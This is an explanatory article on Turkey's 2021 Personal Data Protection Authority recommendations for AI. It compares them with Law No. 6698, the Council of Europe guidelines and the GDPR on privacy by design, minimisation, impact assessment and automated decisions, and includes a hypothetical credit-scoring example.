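# Turkey's 2021 Recommendations on Protecting Personal Data in Artificial Intelligence

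## The document, its legal setting and its Council of Europe model

The Recommendations on the Protection of Personal Data in the Field of Artificial Intelligence are non-binding guidance from Turkey's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Authority (Kişisel Verileri Koruma Kurumu, "the Authority"). The Authority published them on its website on 15 September 2021 under the title *Yapay Zeka Alanında Kişisel Verilerin Korunmasına Dair Tavsiyeler*. They cover AI systems that work with information about identifiable people. They are addressed to the companies and individuals who develop, produce or supply such systems, and to "decision-makers", a term the Authority did not define.

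This was the Authority's first publication on AI-based applications, according to the law firm White & Case's *The Recommendations Regarding Data Protection in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*. Faruk Bilir, the Authority's president, later told a Turkish parliamentary commission on AI that the document was the first on AI to appear in Turkey, as far as the Authority could establish, according to the commission's minutes in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025). That is doubtful, since the government had issued its National Artificial Intelligence Strategy a few weeks earlier, in August 2021.

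### The Authority and Law No. 6698

A 2010 amendment to Article 20 of Turkey's constitution added a right to demand the protection of one's personal data and left the details to a statute. Parliament passed that statute, the *Personal Data Protection Law* (2016), on 24 March 2016, and it came into force on 7 April as Law No. 6698. Its drafters considered only the European Union's Directive 95/46/EC, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), although the EU was about to replace the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Parliament has since moved the Law closer to the GDPR, and the government aims to finish aligning it by the end of 2026, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Personal Data Protection Bulletin*.

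The Authority is a public body with its own legal personality and a formal link to the Ministry of Justice, though Bilir told the commission that it performs its tasks independently. A nine-member Board makes its decisions. Parliament elects five members in proportion to the strength of the parties, and the President of the Republic chooses the other four. The Authority began work on 12 January 2017 and spends much of its time on complaints. By February 2025 it had received 47,329 notices, complaints and applications, closed 45,480, and imposed fines of about 984 million lira.

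Law No. 6698 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, who is called the data subject. Bilir said the Authority reads this definition broadly, so that it includes the name and address a customer gives when shopping. Companies and the dead are not data subjects under the Law, although other statutes give both some protection. Processing means practically anything done with data by automated means, from collection and storage to alteration and transfer. Training a model on customer records is therefore processing, and so is running the finished model on a new applicant's file.

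A party's duties depend on whether it is a data controller or a data processor. The controller determines the purposes and means of the processing and is responsible for the filing system. The processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and with its authorisation. If a bank decides to score loan applicants with an AI model and hires a cloud company to run it, the bank is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. The bank then has most of the duties, but the two are jointly responsible for data security.

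Article 4 of the Law contains the general principles:

- lawfulness and fairness;
- accuracy and, where necessary, currency of the data;
- specified, explicit and legitimate purposes;
- data that are relevant, limited and proportionate to those purposes;
- storage for no longer than legislation or the purpose requires.

Bilir told the commission that processing by AI systems must observe these principles like any other processing. The controller must also meet at least one of eight conditions in Article 5, or the Authority regards the processing as unlawful. The best known condition is explicit consent. Others include an express provision in a statute, the needs of a contract with the data subject, and the controller's legitimate interests, which count only if the processing does not violate the data subject's fundamental rights.

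Article 6 sets stricter conditions for a closed list of special categories of personal data: race and ethnic origin, political opinion, religious and philosophical belief, appearance, membership of associations, foundations or trade unions, health, sexual life, criminal convictions and security measures, and biometric and genetic data. Bilir explained that disclosing such data can expose a person to discrimination or other harm. Controllers may process them only under listed exceptions and must take the additional measures that the Board determines. Parliament rewrote the exceptions in 2024, with effect from 1 June; Mondaq's *Turkish Data Protection Law 2024* details the amendment. Developers who follow the Authority's 2021 advice to respect the rules on special categories therefore face different rules from those in force when the Authority wrote it.

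### Structure, definitions and addressees

The Recommendations have a general part, a part for developers, manufacturers and service providers, and a part for decision-makers. *Turkish Data Protection Authority's Approach in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, by Gürkaynak, Yıldız and colleagues, gives the fullest English rendering, which the trade site Mondaq first published on 21 September 2021. This rendering has ten points in the first part, fourteen in the second and twelve in the third.

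According to *Yapay Zekâ Alanında Kişisel Verilerin Korunmasına İlişkin Tavsiyeler Yayımlandı* (Kaledelen, Engin and Alkan, 2021), the Authority defines AI as the analysis of characteristics unique to humans and their transfer to machines. The field therefore deals with algorithms and software that can think, interpret and decide like a person. As a legal definition, this is too loose to distinguish an AI system from an ordinary credit-scoring program. That matters little in practice, because the binding rules apply to any automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI.

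The definitions of the three technical actors are more useful. Ezgi Turgut Bilgiç, an assistant expert at the Authority, explained them to the parliamentary commission on 11 February 2025 and gave an example of each. A developer is a natural or legal person, such as a software company, that develops content and applications for any product belonging to an AI system. A manufacturer, such as a production laboratory that offers solutions with AI built in, produces the software, hardware and other products that make up these systems. A service provider uses AI-based systems, data collection systems, software and devices to offer products or services. Turgut Bilgiç's example was infrastructure providers that combine AI-based data collection and processing with an integrated service.

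One company can fill all three roles, for example if it writes a chatbot and runs it for the public. The larger difficulty is that these roles do not match those in Law No. 6698. A firm that sells a finished model and never decides how its customers use personal data may be a developer without being a controller, in which case most of the Law's duties fall on the customer. The Authority's advice still applies to such a firm while it is designing the model. To connect the two sets of roles, the Authority recommends that participants establish at the start of each project who is the controller and who is the processor.

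### Legal force

The Recommendations impose no new legal duties, and nobody can be fined merely for departing from them. But much of their advice repeats requirements of Law No. 6698, which controllers must follow. Bilir did not present the Recommendations to parliament as a substitute for legislation. He said that even Law No. 6698 does not fully cover AI systems and that Turkey should pass a separate AI statute.

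The advice on informing data subjects, for example, partly overlaps with a binding duty. In the rendering by Gürkaynak and colleagues, people who interact with an application should be told the reasons for the processing, the details of the methods and the possible conclusions. Article 10 of the Law requires the controller to tell data subjects who it is, why it processes their data, to whom it may transfer the data and for what purposes, how and on what legal basis it collects the data, and what rights they have. The article does not mention the possible conclusions of the processing. Under Article 18, a controller that fails to provide the required information risks a fine of 5,000 to 100,000 lira, before the yearly revaluation of such amounts.

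The Recommendations advise involving academic institutions in designing ethical and socially oriented applications, and seeking the opinion of impartial experts where transparency is difficult. Law No. 6698 does not require controllers to do either, let alone developers who are not controllers, so a company can ignore this advice without committing a misdemeanour.

Even advisory points may acquire some weight over time. CottGroup's *Recommendations on the Protection of Personal Data* (2025), a consultancy paper, notes that the Board has expressly referred in past decisions to the GDPR and to guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators. If the Board reasons from foreign guidance, it may well reason from the Authority's own when judging whether an AI project was fair or proportionate. This is an inference from the Board's past decisions, and it concerns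 how the Law is interpreted. A fine would still need a basis in the statute. That basis is under discussion, because the Constitutional Court's Viennalife decision set off a debate about administrative fines under the Law, according to Gün + Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy Law in Türkiye Key Developments and Predictions*.

### The sources

Gürkaynak and colleagues name three international texts on which the Authority based the Recommendations: the Council of Europe's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection, the OECD Council's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, and the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. They mistakenly credit the ethics guidelines to the "European Council", which consists of the EU's heads of state or government. An independent expert group of the European Commission produced the guidelines in 2019, as TRAI's *Yapay Zeka Etik Ilkeleri ve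 Hukuki Duzenlemeler Raporu* (2024) states. Gürkaynak and colleagues' own footnote also links to a Commission website. The Council of Europe, which is responsible for the first text, is a separate human rights organisation whose members include Turkey and many other countries outside the EU.

The expert group set out seven principles, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, and transparency. Turkish commentators soon began using the same terms. Kaledelen and colleagues advise anyone studying the Recommendations to keep in mind privacy, data governance, transparency, diversity, non-discrimination, fairness and accountability, which make up most of the group's list.

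The Authority's main model for the structure and much of the content, though, was the Council of Europe Guidelines. They come from the committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. On 23 January 2017 the committee had adopted a forerunner, guidelines on big data prepared by Alessandro Mantelero, a private law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin. Germany and Ireland objected, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained, according to Computer Law Review International's *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data*.

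Mantelero then wrote a report on AI, a version of which dates from October 2018. The committee adopted the Guidelines on 25 January 2019 and published them to mark Data Protection Day, 28 January. The Council of Europe's booklet *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019) contains both texts. According to a footnote in the booklet, the Guidelines "follow and build on" the report.

The report explains why the Guidelines, and later the Recommendations, consist of broad principles. Mantelero found that AI was largely unregulated and that personal data had become "both the source and the target of AI applications". He wanted regulation to be based on values (including social and ethical ones), risk assessment and management, and the participation of the people affected. He also argued that detailed provisions cannot keep up with technical change, whereas principles can be reinterpreted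 and leave room for each country's legal and ethical particularities. This argument is reasonable for a text meant for dozens of states, but weaker for a national regulator, which knows its own statute and could be more specific. Kaledelen and colleagues noted that the Turkish text was general and expected sector-by-sector debate about AI ethics to follow.

The two texts have the same division into three parts.

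| Part | Council of Europe Guidelines (2019) | Recommendations (2021), points as counted in the rendering by Gürkaynak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | General guidance: 6 points | General recommendations: 10 points |
| Second | Guidance for developers, manufacturers and service providers: 12 points | Recommendations for developers, manufacturers and service providers: 14 points |
| Third | Guidance for legislators and policy makers: 9 points | Recommendations for decision-makers: 12 points |

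The points also come in a similar order. In the second part, the first six cover the same subjects in the same sequence in both documents: design values, precaution, discrimination, data quality, models taken out of context and the consultation of independent experts. The Authority rearranged the later points somewhat. For instance, the right to object to technologies that influence people's opinions and personal development comes last in the Guidelines but seventh in the Recommendations.

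The Authority's additions are clearest in the general part. The first five points restate the Council of Europe's points on human dignity, data protection principles, risk, and control by data subjects. The other five cover privacy impact assessments, a compliance programme for each project, special categories of data, anonymisation, and the allocation of controller and processor roles. Most of these are working concepts of Law No. 6698, so adding them tied an international text to the statute the Authority enforces.

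### Turkey and Convention 108+

The Guidelines rest on the principles of Convention 108+, the modernised version of Convention 108. Turkey's position differs between the two versions. It signed the original convention on 28 January 1981 but ratified it only on 2 May 2016, a few weeks after Law No. 6698 came into force. The convention took effect for Turkey on 1 September 2016. These dates come from *Avrupa Konseyi Sözleşmeleri*, the Turkish Justice Ministry's list of Council of Europe treaties.

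Convention 108+ was created by an amending protocol, number 223 in the Council of Europe's treaty series, which dates from a ministerial meeting at Elsinore in May 2018. The ministry's list does not include the protocol. The latest dates on the list are from the summer of 2021, so the omission is fair evidence that Turkey had neither signed nor ratified the protocol when the Authority published the Recommendations, but much weaker evidence about the years since.

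This may explain a difference in wording. The Council of Europe committee tells developers to choose an approach consistent with Convention 108+, "in particular with Article 10.2", and ties the rights of data subjects to Article 9 of that treaty. In the English version by Gürkaynak and colleagues, the corresponding Turkish points refer only to national and international regulations, documents and legislation. Whatever the Authority's reason, a Turkish data subject who wants to enforce one of these points must therefore look for it in Law No. 6698 or in the original Convention 108.

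### The booklet of April 2025

In April 2025 the Authority issued a booklet with the same title as the Recommendations, No. 76 in its publication series. Some commentators took it for a new guide. CottGroup calls it "the 2025 guide" and describes its separate treatment of developers, manufacturers, service providers and decision-makers as a first for Turkey, although the Authority had made that division in 2021. The Authority had shared the Recommendations on social media on 11 February 2025, and a law firm's note from around that time, Gün + Partners' *Recommendations from the Personal Data Protection Authority*, had already presented them as newly issued.

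The minutes of the parliamentary commission suggest otherwise. On the same day, 11 February, Bilir gave the chairman a brochure of the Recommendations and said the document dated from 2021. He also described the Authority's work in progress, including a collection of academic articles and a guide on generative AI, but did not mention any revision of the 2021 text.

A comparison of the content supports the same conclusion. The Authority circulated the recommendations again on 11 July 2025, after the booklet had come out, and Gün + Partners' *Recommendations by the Turkish Personal Data Protection Authority* reproduces the fourteen points for developers, manufacturers and service providers. They match the fourteen in the 2021 rendering by Gürkaynak and colleagues one for one and in the same order. Some words differ. For example, the later version refers to decisions based "solely" on automated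 processing, and the 2021 English lacks that word. But the equivalent Turkish word, *münhasıran*, is already in the 2021 summary by Kaledelen and colleagues, so that difference at least is a matter of translation.

CottGroup's article includes some material that is not in the 2021 summaries, such as a reference to an AI register kept by EU institutions and an example about health and exercise apps. These look like the firm's own illustrations, since its main points otherwise follow the 2021 text closely. The booklet therefore seems to be a reissue, with no sign of a change in substance. The Authority published its guide on generative AI, which Bilir had told the commission was nearly finished, as a separate document on 24 November 2025. Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues note that this guide also interprets existing principles without adding binding rules.

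## Privacy by design, data minimisation and impact assessment

Much of the Authority's advice concerns choices a company makes before it uses its AI system with any customer. A developer can delete a column from a table in minutes, but removing that column's influence from a model already trained on it usually means training the model again.

### Compliance from the design stage

As Gürkaynak and colleagues describe the recommendations, AI projects that process personal data should comply with data protection law from their first stage, and data protection principles should govern the design and management of every system. This is known as privacy by design. The Authority also wants each project to have its own data protection compliance programme. A general company policy would not be enough, since a bank's chatbot, fraud detector and credit model may use different data and carry different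 risks.

The Council of Europe lists privacy by design and by default among the key elements of AI development. "By default" means a system processes only the necessary data unless the user chooses otherwise. Article 10.2 of Convention 108+, which the Guidelines highlight, requires controllers to examine the likely impact of processing before it starts and to design the processing to prevent or minimise interference with people's rights.

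Law No. 6698 has no article on privacy by design comparable to Article 25 of the GDPR. The nearest provisions are the general principles in Article 4 and the duty in Article 12 to take technical and organisational measures against unlawful processing and access. A poor design therefore breaks the Law only once the company processes data in violation of one of these provisions. With AI, that can happen well before launch, because training is a form of processing. A Mondaq article on AI and Turkish data protection law calls the Article 4 principles the first threshold and adds that consent cannot make up for a failure to meet them. It also cites the view of the French regulator, CNIL, that a developer must determine the purposes of the learning and production phases separately. A project programme could state a purpose for each phase. The Authority's 2025 guide on generative AI recommends privacy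 both by design and by default, according to Mondaq's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guide Published*.

The advice to decide at the start who is controller and who is processor is also part of privacy by design. According to Gürkaynak and colleagues, the legal relationship between the parties should also comply with data protection legislation. The parties should identify any joint controllers, according to Mondaq, partly to determine who must inform the data subjects. Law No. 6698 has no article on joint controllers like Article 26 of the GDPR, so the parties have to set out more of their responsibilities by contract. Roles can change during a project, for instance when a processor starts to use its client's data for its own products.

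### Data minimisation

The Authority advises developers to evaluate the quality, nature, source, amount, category and content of personal data, then use as little of it as possible and constantly monitor the resulting model. The Council of Europe lists only quality, nature, origin and amount. Adding category and content is useful because a small dataset can still be intrusive. For example, a field for a medical diagnosis hardly changes the amount of data, but it is far more sensitive than a field for the length of a loan.

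An earlier Council of Europe draft of the Guidelines explains how minimisation and monitoring are connected. Developers would start with a limited amount of training data and monitor the model's accuracy as they added more. If accuracy hardly improved, they would have evidence that the extra data were unnecessary. The adopted Guidelines no longer mention starting small, though they still tell developers to reduce "unnecessary, redundant or marginal data" during development and training. The draft's order is better because a developer who starts with all the data and removes some later has already processed the excess.

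The Guidelines also suggest synthetic data, which a computer generates from a model of real data to resemble the originals. The summaries by Gürkaynak and colleagues, Kaledelen and colleagues and White & Case don't mention this suggestion, but summaries often omit examples, so this is weak evidence that the Authority left it out. Synthetic data would be one way to follow the Authority's advice, though a generator that copies its source too closely can reproduce details of real people.

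Law No. 6698 does not use the term "data minimisation", but the principle follows from the requirement in Article 4 that data be relevant, limited and proportionate to their purpose. According to the TBMM minutes, Bilir said the Authority applies the principle by asking what the purpose is, what data serve as the means, and whether the two are in balance.

Bilir's example was a settled line of decisions on sports centres that took fingerprints, retina scans or palm data from members to control entry and exit. The Authority considers this disproportionate because a card, even one without a name on it, would serve the same purpose. Bilir added that biometric data are unique and cannot be forged, although researchers have made fake fingerprints that fool scanners. A better reason for caution is that members cannot replace a leaked fingerprint the way they can replace a lost card.

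Bilir said that the Authority, the Constitutional Court and the Council of State (Turkey's highest administrative court) all reject biometric checks on employees' working hours for the same reason. Ednan Arslan, a member of the commission, replied that nearly all public institutions use them. Bilir said he did not know of any that did. He explained that, for public bodies, the Authority has disciplinary rules applied and stops the processing. If Arslan was right, this standard has had limited effect on practice, despite being clear.

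### The demand for data in machine learning

The sports-centre case was easy in one respect, because the less intrusive method worked just as well. Developers of machine learning systems seldom have such a clear choice, since more data often make a model slightly more accurate and almost any data field can be presented as useful. According to the TBMM minutes, Turgut Bilgiç said that AI systems scan data on a large scale and may use many kinds of personal data to make accurate predictions, including data that nobody gave them directly.

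Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, makes data minimisation harder. These networks generally need more examples than simpler methods, and they can work directly on text and images. In an older credit model, an analyst chose each variable and could explain why. A network trained on customers' letters learns its own features, so its developer cannot easily review the category and content of everything it uses. Developers also want to keep the training data after the first version is finished, rather than delete them, so that they can test or improve the model.

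Minimisation can be read as a rule about necessity, with no fixed ceiling on the amount of data. A model that detects a rare disease may need a million scans, and the principle would then allow it to use them all. This reading is sound, but it could make the principle meaningless if developers alone decide what they need. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has set a useful limit. Mondaq reports that when a controller relies on legitimate interests, it cannot prove that processing data is necessary just because the data might help a prediction. The controller should define its objectives and justify each type of data. The British view is not binding in Turkey, but it fits Bilir's comparison of means and purpose.

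Technical methods can reduce the conflict further. In federated learning, the model trains on users' devices, so the developer does not have to gather the raw data in one place. Differential privacy adds statistical noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person from the result, which usually makes the result less accurate. Both methods reduce the exposure of personal data more than they reduce its use, so a developer would still have to explain why it needs each field.

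The renderings of the Recommendations give no threshold for how much intrusion a given level of accuracy justifies, and a general text could hardly set one that suits both cancer diagnosis and film recommendations. A developer can still record what each type of data contributes and explain why that contribution justified the intrusion.

### Anonymisation and special categories

The Authority recommends that developers anonymise data if they can achieve the same result without processing personal data. In their Turkish summary, Kaledelen and colleagues describe this as a result "of the same effect" (*aynı etkide*). A strict reading would let developers keep personal data whenever anonymisation made a model even slightly worse. Under a reading closer to the proportionality test, developers would anonymise the data if the anonymous version still served the purpose adequately.

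Article 3 of Law No. 6698 defines anonymisation as making it impossible to link data with an identified or identifiable person, "even through matching them with other data" (White & Case translation). Removing names is therefore not enough, because a record with a birth date, a district and the date of a loan may identify someone when compared with another list. Bilir gave the commission a related example, an illegal program that revealed the identities of everyone in a household when the user entered one person's national identity number.

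Bilir expected anonymity to become one of the most debated questions about AI. According to the TBMM minutes, he said that large technology companies describe the data in their systems as anonymous, and he contrasted this with the Law's definition, which requires that no link to a person remain. He added that work in the EU does not refer to 100 per cent anonymity. He also mentioned the view that somebody can always connect data to a person in some way, but did not say whether he shared it.

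If perfect anonymity is impossible and the Law accepts nothing less, anonymising a training set based on real people reduces risk but does not take the data outside the Law. The GDPR has a more workable test. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including the cost and time required. Until the Authority openly adopts a similar test, a cautious developer would anonymise data where possible but still treat it as personal.

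The Authority recommends that technical and administrative measures be applied more strictly to special categories of data, in line with Article 6 of the Law. AI makes these categories harder to separate from ordinary data because a model can infer sensitive facts from it. For example, regular payments to a pharmacy may indicate an illness even if no field is labelled "health".

### Bias, outside experts and affected groups

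The Authority advises developers to prevent discrimination, prejudice and other harm to data subjects at every stage of processing, including collection. Mondaq connects this advice to the principle of lawfulness and fairness in Article 4. The Council of Europe also says explicitly that developers should look for unintentional and hidden biases. Such biases often come from the training data. If a lender's staff refused certain groups too readily in the past, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same. Deleting the field that identifies the group may not help if occupation or address also reveals it.

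Data minimisation can conflict with fairness. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer needs to know, or at least estimate, who belongs to that minority. Ethnic origin is a special category of personal data, and Article 6 of Turkey's Personal Data Protection Law contains no exception for bias testing. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data for that purpose under strict conditions. A Turkish developer would have to rely on another exception, such as explicit consent, or test with aggregate figures that may conceal bias.

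The Authority recommends consulting outside experts, who can find faults that a developer has overlooked. The Council of Europe goes further by encouraging companies to set up independent committees of experts from a range of fields. It says these committees may be particularly important in predictive justice and in crime prevention and detection, because competing interests and rights limit openness in those areas. It also asks policy makers to ensure that the committees are independent, which is sensible because a company that chooses and pays its own experts can also stop consulting them.

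According to Gürkaynak and colleagues, the Authority encourages risk assessment with the active participation of the individuals and groups most likely to be affected. Kaledelen and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that developers should also ensure active participation. For instance, people refused loans may know that seasonal workers have irregular incomes but repay reliably after the harvest, which a data scientist could miss. Participation does not guarantee a fair system, because those who attend may not represent the rest and the company can ignore them. It would help if the company recorded their objections and explained its response.

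### Algorithm models taken out of context

According to the definition reported by Gürkaynak and colleagues, an algorithm model is taken out of context when it is designed for one AI model and later used for another purpose or another AI model. The Authority advises carefully evaluating the harm this could cause to individuals and society. Usually a person or company puts the algorithm to a new use, although White & Case's description of algorithms that "deviate from the design purpose" could suggest that the algorithm changes by itself.

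The Council of Europe warns against taking data or models out of context, which means ignoring the circumstances in which people will use an AI system. For example, a hospital might train a model to predict which patients will miss appointments, and an employer might then buy it to predict absence from work. Even if the model was accurate in the hospital, the employer could end up treating illness as a sign of unreliability.

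Law No. 6698 covers only part of this problem. Article 4 requires a controller to process personal data for specified purposes, and the Law has no equivalent of the GDPR's list of factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the first. The hospital could not simply pass its patient records to the employer. But a finished model may contain no information that identifies a patient, in which case the purpose rule does not obviously prevent its sale. The Authority's advice is useful here because it concerns the model itself.

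The definition suits today's general-purpose models less well. Developers intend large language models for many uses from the start, so there is no single original context to compare with the new one. The company that adapts one for a particular task is better placed to assess the risk, even if it wrote none of the underlying software.

### The privacy impact assessment

The Authority recommends a privacy impact assessment if a project is likely to involve a high risk to the protection of personal data, and recommends deciding whether the processing is lawful as part of that assessment. The assessment is thus meant to inform the decision to proceed, so writing it after launch defeats its purpose. The Council of Europe sets no high-risk threshold and asks all developers, manufacturers and service providers to assess possible adverse consequences for human rights and to take a precautionary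 approach. Under its general guidance, they should also consider the functioning of democracies and social and ethical values, and the Authority recommends a similarly broad view.

Law No. 6698, as amended in 2024, does not require an impact assessment. Article 12 requires controllers to carry out or commission the necessary audits of their own organisations, but an audit can come after processing has begun. Skipping the assessment is therefore not a violation in itself, although it may make it harder for a company to show later that its processing was proportionate.

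The versions given by Gürkaynak and colleagues, Kaledelen and colleagues, and White & Case do not define high risk, set out a method for the impact assessment, or mention publishing or later reviewing it. Turgut Bilgiç told the parliamentary commission that the assessment has a substantial technical side, but gave no further criteria. A company could follow the advice by completing a two-page checklist, or decide that its risk was not high and skip the assessment.

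Article 35 of the GDPR settles most of these points. It requires an assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and it names three cases in particular:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of special categories of data or of data on criminal convictions;
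- large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas.

National regulators must also publish lists of other processing that requires an assessment. At a minimum, the controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess its necessity, proportionality and risks, and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives where appropriate, which gives participatory assessment a legal basis that it lacks in Turkey. It must also review the processing where necessary, at least when the risk changes. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting the processing.

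The GDPR does not require controllers to publish impact assessments. EU regulators recommended in 2017 that they consider publishing at least a summary, which is a reasonable compromise between scrutiny and trade secrets. The Authority could adopt most of this as guidance without waiting for parliament, but only a statute could make it compulsory. According to EY's *2025 yılında dijital hukuk alanında yaşanan gelişmeler*, the government planned in its programme of 5 September 2025 to finish aligning the Law with the GDPR in the third quarter of 2026. Erdem & Erdem report a slightly later target, the end of that year. Full alignment would include an impact assessment duty like the one in Article 35.

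### A hypothetical credit-scoring model

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a consumer lender wants a model to predict which applicants will default. It has records of 60,000 past loans and is considering 36 data fields. Following the idea of starting small, it trains trial versions on 20,000 records and tests them on another 10,000, including 800 for loans that defaulted. In each test, the model approves the 8,000 loans with the lowest predicted risk, and the lender counts how many of those defaulted.

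| Fields, added in this order | Number of fields | Defaults among the 8,000 approved loans | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, repayment history, employment and loan terms | 12 | 400 | Keep |
| Monthly totals of account income and spending | 6 | 340 | Keep |
| Itemised card purchases, excluding medical ones | 15 | 336 | Drop |
| Pharmacy and hospital payments | 3 | Not tested | Drop |

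The monthly totals prevent 60 defaults, so the lender can reasonably call them necessary. The 15 fields on purchases prevent only four more, or one for every 2,000 approved loans, and reveal where and when customers shop, so the lender drops them. It excludes medical payments before testing, because they may reveal customers' health and the lender would struggle to find an exception in Article 6. Consent would be doubtful if applicants felt they had to give it to get a loan. The final model uses 18 fields, half the original number.

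The lender also considers anonymisation. It replaces names with codes for training, which makes a leak less harmful, but it still has the original files and can match them to the codes, so the data remain personal under Article 3 and the Law still applies.

Next the lender checks for bias. Of the 9,200 test loans that borrowers repaid, women took out 3,200 and men 6,000. The 18-field model would have refused 640 of these women (20 per cent) and 900 of the men (15 per cent). The lender traces most of the difference to a field for uninterrupted employment, which penalises maternity leave, and replaces it with total years of work. The model now refuses 560 of the women (17.5 per cent) and 986 of the men (16.4 per cent), while defaults among approved loans rise from 340 to 346. The lender accepts the six extra defaults and records its reasons. It also notes that the test gives little information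 about applicants whom its staff used to refuse, because the records cover only people who received loans.

The lender chose the purpose and the data fields, so it is the controller. A software firm that trains the model solely on the lender's instructions is a processor. If the firm kept the 60,000 records to build a product for other lenders, it would be a controller for that purpose and would need its own legal basis. Selling the finished model to a landlord for screening tenants would mean using it out of context, since it was trained to predict loan defaults and nobody has tested it on rent payments.

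Law No. 6698 does not require the lender to carry out an impact assessment, but under the Recommendations it should, because the model evaluates many people's finances and a wrong score may lead to a refused loan. In the EU, Article 35 of the GDPR would make the assessment compulsory if the lender based its decisions on the scores. The 36 fields considered, the reasons for dropping 18, and the results for women and men already provide most of the material. The lender should still ask a consumer association and some former applicants what it has missed, and decide before launch how a refused applicant can challenge the result.

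## Human intervention, objection and user control

A lender deciding how a refused applicant can challenge a score will find several relevant safeguards in the Recommendations. Four of them sound alike but work differently:

- Developers should design products so that nobody faces a decision that rests solely on automated processing and ignores that person's views.
- People should be able to object after a system has produced a result about them.
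- Human beings should have a role in the decision itself.
- People who receive a suggestion from an AI system should be free not to rely on it.

A company can provide human intervention, a way to object or user control without providing the others. For example, a bank might accept objections but have software answer them, so no human intervenes. It might instead have an employee review every file without hearing from the applicant, whose views then have no effect on the decision.

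### Solely automated decisions in three texts

*Yapay Zeka Sistemleri Kullanılarak Yapılan İşleme Faaliyetlerinde Kişisel Verilerin Korunması* (2024), by the civil law professor Emel Badur, paraphrases the Recommendations closely in Turkish, and Kaledelen and colleagues summarise them. Both report the advice on designing products, but only Kaledelen and colleagues mention the person's views. This matters because, on a literal reading, a developer could keep a fully automated decision as long as a person, or perhaps a system, considered the applicant's views.

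Both versions refer to a decision that "will affect" the person. Convention 108+ sets a higher threshold, requiring a decision "significantly affecting" the person. If the Authority used "will affect", its advice also covers minor decisions, such as which customers receive a discount code.

Article 11(1)(g) of Law No. 6698 lets people object to an unfavorable result produced by analyzing their data exclusively through automated systems. Badur points out that the provision involves both "profiling" and "automated decision-making", though parliament neither used nor defined those terms here. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict someone's characteristics, such as reliability or financial situation.

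Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on special categories of data, the controller also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

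| | Recommendations, as reported by Kaledelen and colleagues | Article 11(1)(g) of Law No. 6698 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | Product design that prevents solely automated decisions made without regard to the person's views | Right to object to a result | Right not to be subject to the decision, with three exceptions |
| Timing | Before launch | After the result | Before the decision, with a right to contest it afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions |
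| Effect on the person | Any effect | An adverse result | A legal or similarly significant effect |
| Human intervention | Decision-makers should determine its role | Not mentioned | A right under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Legal force | Advisory | Binding in Turkey | Binding in the EU |

The Recommendations mainly add protection at an earlier stage. The statute allows a lender to launch a fully automated system and wait for complaints, but the Authority advises it to consider applicants' views before launch. The advice also applies to developers that are not controllers, whereas people can use their Article 11 rights only against the controller. Bilir did not make this distinction when he told the parliamentary commission, according to the TBMM minutes, that people have rights against whoever set up an AI system or developed its algorithm. Badur also obscures the distinction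 by writing that the developer or owner of a system can be regarded as the controller.

The Recommendations do not give a refused applicant a legal claim to a better-designed system. Even the binding right to object is weakly protected, because Article 18 of the Law sets no fine for ignoring an objection. The applicant must first complain to the Board, and the lender risks a fine of 25,000 to 1,000,000 lira, before revaluation, only if it then disobeys the Board's decision.

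### The president's reading of the right to object

Bilir told the commission on 11 February 2025 that the Authority attaches great importance to the right to object. He called it indispensable because automated decisions on hiring, credit and insurance can be complex and hard to understand. He also made two points that go beyond the text of Article 11.

Bilir said, first, that people should be able to object to any result, because whether a result is good or bad can depend on one's point of view. A bank's software might, for instance, approve a larger loan than the customer can comfortably repay, with the harm appearing only months later. For this reason he preferred the EU's rule, which he called more comprehensive. That rule covers favourable results as well as unfavourable ones, but only if they have a legal or similarly significant effect. A slightly worse discount could therefore fall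 under Turkey's Article 11 but be too trivial for the EU's Article 22.

Bilir also said that "exclusively automated" means without human intervention, and that the right to object in fact requires such intervention. This makes sense because, if the same software analyses the same data again, it will normally return the same score and the objection will achieve nothing.

The statute refers to a result "against" the person (*aleyhine*) and does not specify who must deal with the objection. Bilir was describing how the Authority thinks the right should work, but a court could follow the statute's narrower wording. Amending Article 11 would be safer than relying on his interpretation.

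### Who may decline to rely on an AI system

In its guidance, the Council of Europe asks policy makers to preserve the role of human intervention in decision-making and the "freedom of human decision makers" not to rely on an AI system's recommendations. This protects people such as judges, doctors and loan officers, who may come under pressure to follow the software.

The Turkish versions protect a different group. Badur writes that *bireylerin* (individuals') freedom not to rely on the result of AI suggestions must be protected. Kaledelen and colleagues also use *bireylerin*, but call this freedom a right and say that decision-makers should establish it. The verb in both, *güvenmemek*, can mean "not to rely on" or "not to trust". Badur also reports the freedom under the advice to developers, manufacturers and service providers, this time using *kişilerin* (persons'), while Kaledelen and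 colleagues list it only under the advice to decision-makers.

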